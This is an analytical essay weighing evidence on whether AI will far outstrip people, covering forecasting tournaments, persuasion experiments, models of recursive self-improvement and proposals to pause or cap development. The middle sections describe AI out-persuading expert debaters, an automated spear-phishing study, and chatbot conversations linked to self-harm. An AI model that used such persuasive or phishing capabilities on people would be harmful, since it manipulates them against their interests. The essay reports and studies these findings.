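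This is good evidence that more analysis of ordinary survey data gains very little, but weaker evidence that lives are unpredictable. Four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and the surveys couldn't record everything that matters, such as a parent's argument with a landlord the week before an eviction. An AI with records of millions of families, or with daily information about one, might do much better. But that would be mainly because it had more information, and people with the same records and statistical software might improve too.

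### The score a perfect forecaster gets

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose that an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *f*. The expected score is

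*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The last term is the forecaster's own error. The term before it remains even when the forecast is exactly right. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect forecaster still expects to score

0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

Someone who says 60 percent instead has an expected score of 0.22. The error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score, so detecting it takes a great many questions.

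In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested and 0.081 for superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments (lower is better). If the superforecasters had known the true probabilities, the AI was typically off by about 14 percentage points. But nobody knows how close they came to the best achievable score. A score of 0.081 would be the best achievable if every event had a true probability of about 9 or 91 percent, but mediocre if most of the outcomes were nearly certain in advance.

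The floor also depends on what the forecaster can know. A candidate may seem to have a 70 percent chance of winning to someone who has read the polls, and a 95 percent chance to someone who has seen the early returns. AI can lower its floor by reading more. This is its most obvious way to outperform human forecasters, and it could work even if people already reason about the evidence as well as possible.

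### AI against superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so AI can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions are about data series, such as a share price or an economic statistic. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are more often about one-off events.

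When the institute introduced the test, expert forecasters clearly beat every AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters were still first overall in April 2026 and led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In July the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, was slightly ahead of the superforecasters' median on market questions, but the institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. On data questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters, but those rankings were preliminary.

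The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with how people performed two years ago. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

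*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis, found a different problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, so anyone can do quite well by copying it. By August, 442 of the entrants with enough results had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. If both mostly followed the market, we can learn little from their equal scores about which has the better judgement.

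Tests on past questions can give results sooner, but the AI's search engine may return pages written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the EA Forum, describes one such test in which an AI scored 0.108 and superforecasters 0.111 (lower is better). Even if the AI saw no such pages, such a small lead would be hard to distinguish from luck. If two forecasters' scores typically differ by 0.1 on any one question, establishing an average difference of 0.003 takes more than 4,000 independent questions.

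Live tournaments avoid both the old baseline and the leaks. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and AI also came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The questions covered many subjects, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Luck helps decide who finishes first in a large field, and the human entrants were not a coordinated team.

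A year earlier, the same writer had thought AI couldn't compete on social and political questions, but now thinks it is close. AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Like people, it still sometimes misapplies probability or is too confident.

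One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the many traders who lost money with AI don't make the news. Such a gain also doesn't require a large lead in accuracy. Suppose a trader can identify events that are priced at 50 percent but have a 55 percent chance of happening, and stakes a tenth of their money each time. After 1,000 independent bets, the trader would typically have about 150 times the starting sum, ignoring fees, with a Brier score only 0.0025 better than the market's.

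### What a wide lead in forecasting would mean

A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. An AI with the same advantage over superforecasters would predict events 1,500 days away, or about four years, as well as they predict events 300 days away. Nobody has shown that an AI can do this, and testing it would take years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI that spent five minutes on research and gave a 7 percent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The estimate looks sensible, but no one can score it until then.

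AI also has less of a track record on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate, which matter most to decision-makers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought it was still behind top superforecasters on them.

In the institute's earlier data, AI improved by about 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate, it would reach a perfect score of zero about five years after matching superforecasters. The best achievable score is above zero, so progress has to slow before then. Narayanan and Kapoor believe people are already near the limit, which is right if progress levels off soon but wrong if AI's score first falls well below the superforecasters'.

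For now, their forecasting prediction holds. AI has caught up with trained forecasters on common types of question and has beaten many of them in one open contest. It has not clearly outperformed a current team of superforecasters with simple tools on geopolitical or any other questions. But AI closed most of the gap within about a year, so the prediction could easily be proved wrong soon.

### Debaters and canvassers

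The evidence on persuasion is much clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

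The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

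| Persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points, roughly 50 percent more than the debaters did before coaching. The highest estimate for any individual, a coached debater, was four points lower than AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person, depending on the persuader's group.

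In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with having an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

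### Why AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across all the groups, human and AI. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The researchers can't say why the number matters. More claims may have a cumulative effect, make it more likely that one of them appeals to the reader, or simply look like a strong case.

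The AI's whole advantage in these conversations appears to have come from speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor had argued is irrelevant in most areas outside games like chess. At equal speed, the best people were as persuasive as AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people are near the limit of skill. Their prediction also allows humans to work in teams and use simple tools, but the debaters in the experiments could do neither. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A team of five debaters with a good file of ready-made paragraphs might have closed much of the gap.

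The advantage also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

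### Whether persuasion levels off

More computing power seems to improve persuasion slowly. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and others compared political messages from 24 models and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than those a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

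AI has more room to become more persuasive in conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, found that a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about five points, similar to AI's present lead over elite debaters. Training models specifically to persuade had a larger effect, increasing persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, while better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Developers can make such changes cheaply, but they can't keep getting the same gain from them.

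Extra effort has diminishing returns too. In the comparison with debaters, tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 raised the AI's effect by about four points. Another tripling might add four more, but the AI's replies, at about 1,900 words per conversation, already take eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and three times as many words would take almost 25. A more capable AI could choose better claims instead of making more of them, but nobody has measured how much more persuasive that would make it.

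People gained little from practice. The coached debaters spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Acting against one's own interests

None of these experiments tested what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and many give to charity gladly. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed for this reason an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus, so it would be unfair to count a £1 donation against them.

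*AI is not normal technology* cites cases in which people harmed themselves, or planned to attack someone else, after long conversations with chatbots. These cases suggest that AI can contribute to serious harm, but they don't show that it is more effective at causing such harm than a skilled human manipulator. They include no comparison with human manipulators, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

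Scam emails come closer to a fair test, since clicking on a link from a stranger can be a serious mistake. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received an email that AI had researched and written, 54 percent clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Ordinary scam emails got 12 percent. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a moderate difference between AI and the experts in either direction, and today's models are much more capable. Clicking on a link is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

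The persuasion prediction, as worded, remains untested and may stay untested, because no ethics board would approve an experiment that tries to persuade people to ruin themselves. The broader claim that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion has proved wrong for short text conversations with strangers. In those conversations, AI's lead over trained people was moderate for changing opinions and threefold for small donations. It is unknown whether AI would keep that lead in a face-to-face meeting, or when people can discuss a decision with friends for a week.

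## Whether AI-run research can outpace the rising difficulty of research

AI could improve much faster at forecasting, persuasion and everything else if it took over the work of improving AI. Good and Chalmers expected this to make AI far more capable than people, because each system would design a better one. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks they assumed too much about how long such growth can last.

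### Why growth usually slows

Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will get more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong should start with a low probability, which only strong evidence should raise. He cites a famous 1960 model that projected, from past growth, an infinite world population by 2026.

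Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Thorstad also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject, whoever studies it.

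He also expects bottlenecks, because any step that stays slow holds back the rest. He argues that adding computing power brings less than proportionate gains in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks.

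The argument about linear gains depends on the scale used. For example, a steady gain in Elo rating is exponential growth in the stronger player's odds of winning. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers's example, Alan Turing, worked at a time of easy discoveries. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much worse at designing computers.

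Bostrom argued in more detail. He treated progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence grows only exponentially. Bostrom got an explosion by assuming that the difficulty also falls as intelligence rises. He based this on the assumption that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Bloom and colleagues found that the effort rose 18-fold. Thorstad is right that the history of computing does not show research getting easier.

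### How research can speed up while getting harder

An intelligence explosion could still happen even if research keeps getting harder. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds research effort, which may more than make up for the added difficulty. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that this could happen. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have made a similar argument about the whole economy, in which AI workers would produce the means to run more AI workers.

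The usual model depends on one number. Software efficiency is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing, and *r* is the number of times it doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much effort as the one before:

2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.8

So the research is getting harder. But if AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency also doubles the research done each month. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

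2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The factor is 0.89 for *r* = 1.2, so progress speeds up, and 1.35 for *r* = 0.7, so progress slows down. The difference soon becomes large. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take if the first took six months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |
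| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | just over 3 years |

Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. If better chips had automatically produced a proportional increase in chip research, progress would have accelerated greatly. They didn't, so companies had to keep hiring people and building laboratories.

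When *r* is above 1, the model eventually becomes absurd, because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, all of them finish in less than five years. Real software must have some limit to its efficiency, so the model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the distance to that limit. It also includes the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and the waste when many researchers work on the same problems at once. Genewein and colleagues also expect this kind of growth to flatten out in practice, but nobody knows at what point that would happen in AI research.

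### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading developers grows about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors give

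*r* = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including those by Erdil and colleagues (2024) for chess programs and by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
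| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but they support an explosion less strongly than they appear to. Half of the estimates come from chess programs or computer vision. The estimates also aren't all independent, because *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Eth and Davidson's paper both draw heavily on the same work by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024).

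The ranges are also too wide to support a forecast. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 17 months at the top of Tadepalli's range and about 1,800 years at the bottom. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency has been growing, and published estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, *r* would be about 0.5 if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year and about 2.7 if it grew tenfold.

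### Experiments need chips

The *r* model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs chips as well as ideas, because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose experiments more wisely, or learn from small models what others learn from large ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *L* is the amount of thinking, *K* the amount of computing for experiments, and the two start out equally important, then

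research effort = (½*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Suppose AI increases the amount of thinking a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed. If *σ* is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, no matter how much more thinking AI adds. As *σ* approaches zero, so does the increase in research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, companies should buy a lot more of it per researcher if the two are good substitutes, and only a little more if they aren't. The first version of the analysis gave a *σ* of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. The second gave −0.10, which is impossible in the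 model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

Both versions use the same 27 yearly records. The first measures raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to salaries. Companies bought far more of it per researcher, so it looks like a good substitute for people. The second counts experiments close to the size of the company's best model. The best models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't easily replace them.

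So the disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can't, more efficient algorithms don't solve the problem. These algorithms improve the experiments and the leading models in the same proportion, so a company can run no more full-size experiments than before.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments made up 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing, nine times as much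 as the final training runs. Some of this difference may come from how the two sources define research.

Chips could also limit how much developers gain from ideas they have already found. According to Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only in larger models, AI could discover them using today's chips, but developers would still need more chips before the improvements made much difference.

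### Work that AI can't yet do

More copies can't always make up for a missing ability either. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and adds a second condition for an explosion. AI has to get more efficient at the research tasks it can do, and the share of tasks it can do also has to grow fast enough.

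If AI can do a share *α* of research tasks, and has unlimited computing to do them with, research can speed up by at most

(1 / (1 − *α*))^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If extra work can't make up for any of the shortfall, *σ* is zero, and AI that does nine-tenths of the tasks makes research at most ten times as fast, a limit like the one slow experiments would impose. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, research could become at most about 370 times as fast.

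Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth in *α* from METR's time horizons. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The central estimate is easily fast enough, although the uncertainty range includes values that are too low. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion.

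The simulations may be too optimistic. They leave out the chips needed to run experiments and train new models. They also rank tasks only by how long people take to do them, so a ten-minute task counts as easy even if it requires good judgement. In METR's own tests, AI was much weaker at such tasks.

### What AI contributes now

Much of the evidence about AI's current contribution comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they could without it, which Anthropic suspects is also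 somewhat too high.

AI has improved most where someone else sets the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on how much faster it can make a small training program run. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty expect gains like these to run out because they think an AI agent is like a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low ones.

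There is less evidence that AI can decide what to work on. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude what to do next without showing it what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred those of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. The increase suggests that the models are improving, but the 64 percent doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had made mistakes.

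In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

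Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a lot even if it never acquires good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible, but people would then have to choose the projects and check the results. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if AI writes code faster than people can read it.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how far it has automated its research. According to Tadepalli, its staff divided model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time people spent on them and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic used its own models to make them and has not published the task list. Even so, Anthropic found no sustained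 doubling in the pace of progress in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the tasks at no cost and people did the rest as before, Tadepalli's formula would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times if extra work on one task can't make up for another, and to about 2.2 times with the central value for how far it can. The formula leaves out the help AI gives on tasks that people lead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as in 2024–25 therefore roughly fits substantial but partial automation.

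OpenAI's figures also show rapid adoption. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. That is about $150,000 a year per researcher, so the company presumably finds the agents useful. But spending doesn't show how much faster research goes. In September Naam read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as roughly flat. The company's October results were well above those of March, which fits that reading less well.

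An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and researchers who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please. Still, the result fits Anthropic's account that AI is far better at carrying out research than at directing it.

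### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine evidence of this kind into a single test of the feedback loop between AI and AI research. Progress can accelerate without extra people or chips if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research, which corresponds to *r*, to be about 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and estimate the last term at 6.5. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

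Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If research at Anthropic is now four times as productive, as its staff estimated, the gain is about 9 percent a point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is well short of 15 percent, which would have made research roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and the latest models may add much more per point than the early ones did.

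The calculation is very rough. If *r* were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent and the loop would already be just strong enough. This is stronger evidence that an explosion had not clearly begun by mid-2026 than that one is still far off.

If the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts", which end once most of the cost of training comes from the parts of the process that AI can't improve.

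### Getting far ahead without an explosion

AI could still go far beyond people if *r* is below 1. The model then predicts a slowdown only because it holds the number of chips fixed. If computing power keeps growing and AI does the research, the growth of efficiency settles at a steady rate:

growth rate of efficiency = *r* / (1 − *r*) × growth rate of computing power

For *r* = 0.7, the logarithm of efficiency grows 2.3 times as fast as the logarithm of computing power. If spending stays flat and hardware gets 1.5 times better each year, efficiency grows about 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 3.9-fold a year and more than 700,000-fold in ten years. The annual growth is close to the conservative fourfold rate that Genewein and colleagues use, and it involves no explosion. The calculation assumes that AI can do all the research and that the supply of experiments keeps up.

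Thorstad's arguments don't rule this out. He calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. He considers that too slow for the explosion he is criticising, but it would put AI far ahead of people before 2050. His doubts about measuring intelligence apply here too, and the bottlenecks he describes could slow steady growth as well as an explosion.

Research feedback may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace. If *r* is about 1 and only people do research, efficiency grows no faster than total research effort. If a company with 5,000 employees grew its staff 2.4-fold a year, it would have about 30 million after ten years, which is impossible. Hiring has to slow long before then, and unless AI takes over much of the work, algorithms will improve more slowly too. Part of what looks like the beginning of an explosion could therefore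 be AI replacing growth in staff.

More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop can add to the effect of better algorithms, or even sustain an acceleration by itself if the returns are high enough. It would be slower than the feedback from better algorithms, since factories and power stations take years to build.

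Even if AI research did set off an intelligence explosion, the gains might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. Only the first kind has to improve for AI to keep improving itself, and those abilities are used largely on tasks whose results can be checked. AI's judgement about which drug to test in patients, for example, might improve far more slowly.

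## Whether people will stop development on purpose

Governments or companies could also decide to keep AI near the human level, even if developers knew how to make it far more capable and could do so quickly.

### Delays and caps

A pause stops some or all development for a limited time, and a slower pace spreads the delay over many years. In both cases AI should still reach the same level, but later. A lasting cap forbids AI above some level, so it limits how capable AI becomes for as long as people enforce it.

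Most of what the leading companies proposed in 2026 would only delay AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, outlined a law to slow development. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If far-superhuman AI is ten generations of models away, these waits would delay it by at most two and a half years. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Ten such waits would add at most 20 weeks.

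A wait would matter more in an intelligence explosion, when software efficiency might double every few days. If every doubling depended on a new model, a 90-day wait would allow only about four doublings a year. Efficiency would then grow about 16-fold a year, which is very fast but isn't an explosion.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. If people become more capable by using AI, better AI would raise the limit. The proposal still allows superintelligence, so AI might stay within the limit and outperform any large group of experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where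 the first limit should be or who would check it.

A bill from two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But an American law would not stop developers in China.

### Reasons to expect a halt

Genewein and colleagues think that a large accident, or even a near miss, could make further AI progress politically or commercially impossible even if it remained technically possible. Something similar happened to nuclear power in Germany, which decided after the Fukushima accident in 2011 to close all its reactors and shut the last of them in 2023. China kept building new ones. So an accident can lead one country to give up a valuable technology while others keep using it, though an AI accident might affect many countries at once.

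Genewein and colleagues also cite research showing that the public worries about advanced AI and supports regulating it even if that delays its benefits. But people give up nothing by answering a survey, and their support might shrink if a ban meant waiting longer for a cancer drug. It might also grow if AI put many people out of work. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift.

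Governments would find it easier to enforce a halt on AI than on many other technologies, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Governments that controlled what these two companies sell could largely decide who gets new chips. They would still have to deal with the chips companies already own, and with China's efforts to build its own chip-printing machines.

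People have also held back from other technologies. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, which suggests that human cloning is feasible. Yet in the thirty years since Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. But a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other and gives a country no advantage over its rivals, so few people had much reason to break the bans. People have more reason to keep developing AI, because systems that design drugs or find security flaws are useful almost immediately.

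Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because many governments have wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections and controls on uranium and plutonium helped, much as controls on chips might for AI. Many countries also relied on an ally's weapons instead of building their own. But the states that had nuclear weapons kept improving them for decades. A similar system for AI might stop most countries from building the most capable models while the United States and China kept building them.

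### Reasons to expect development to continue

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic claims a potential market of $30 trillion, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. It also rejects the idea that AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Commercial value is therefore a strong reason to doubt voluntary restraint but a weaker reason to doubt that a law would work. Companies with so much at stake will still lobby against a strict law.

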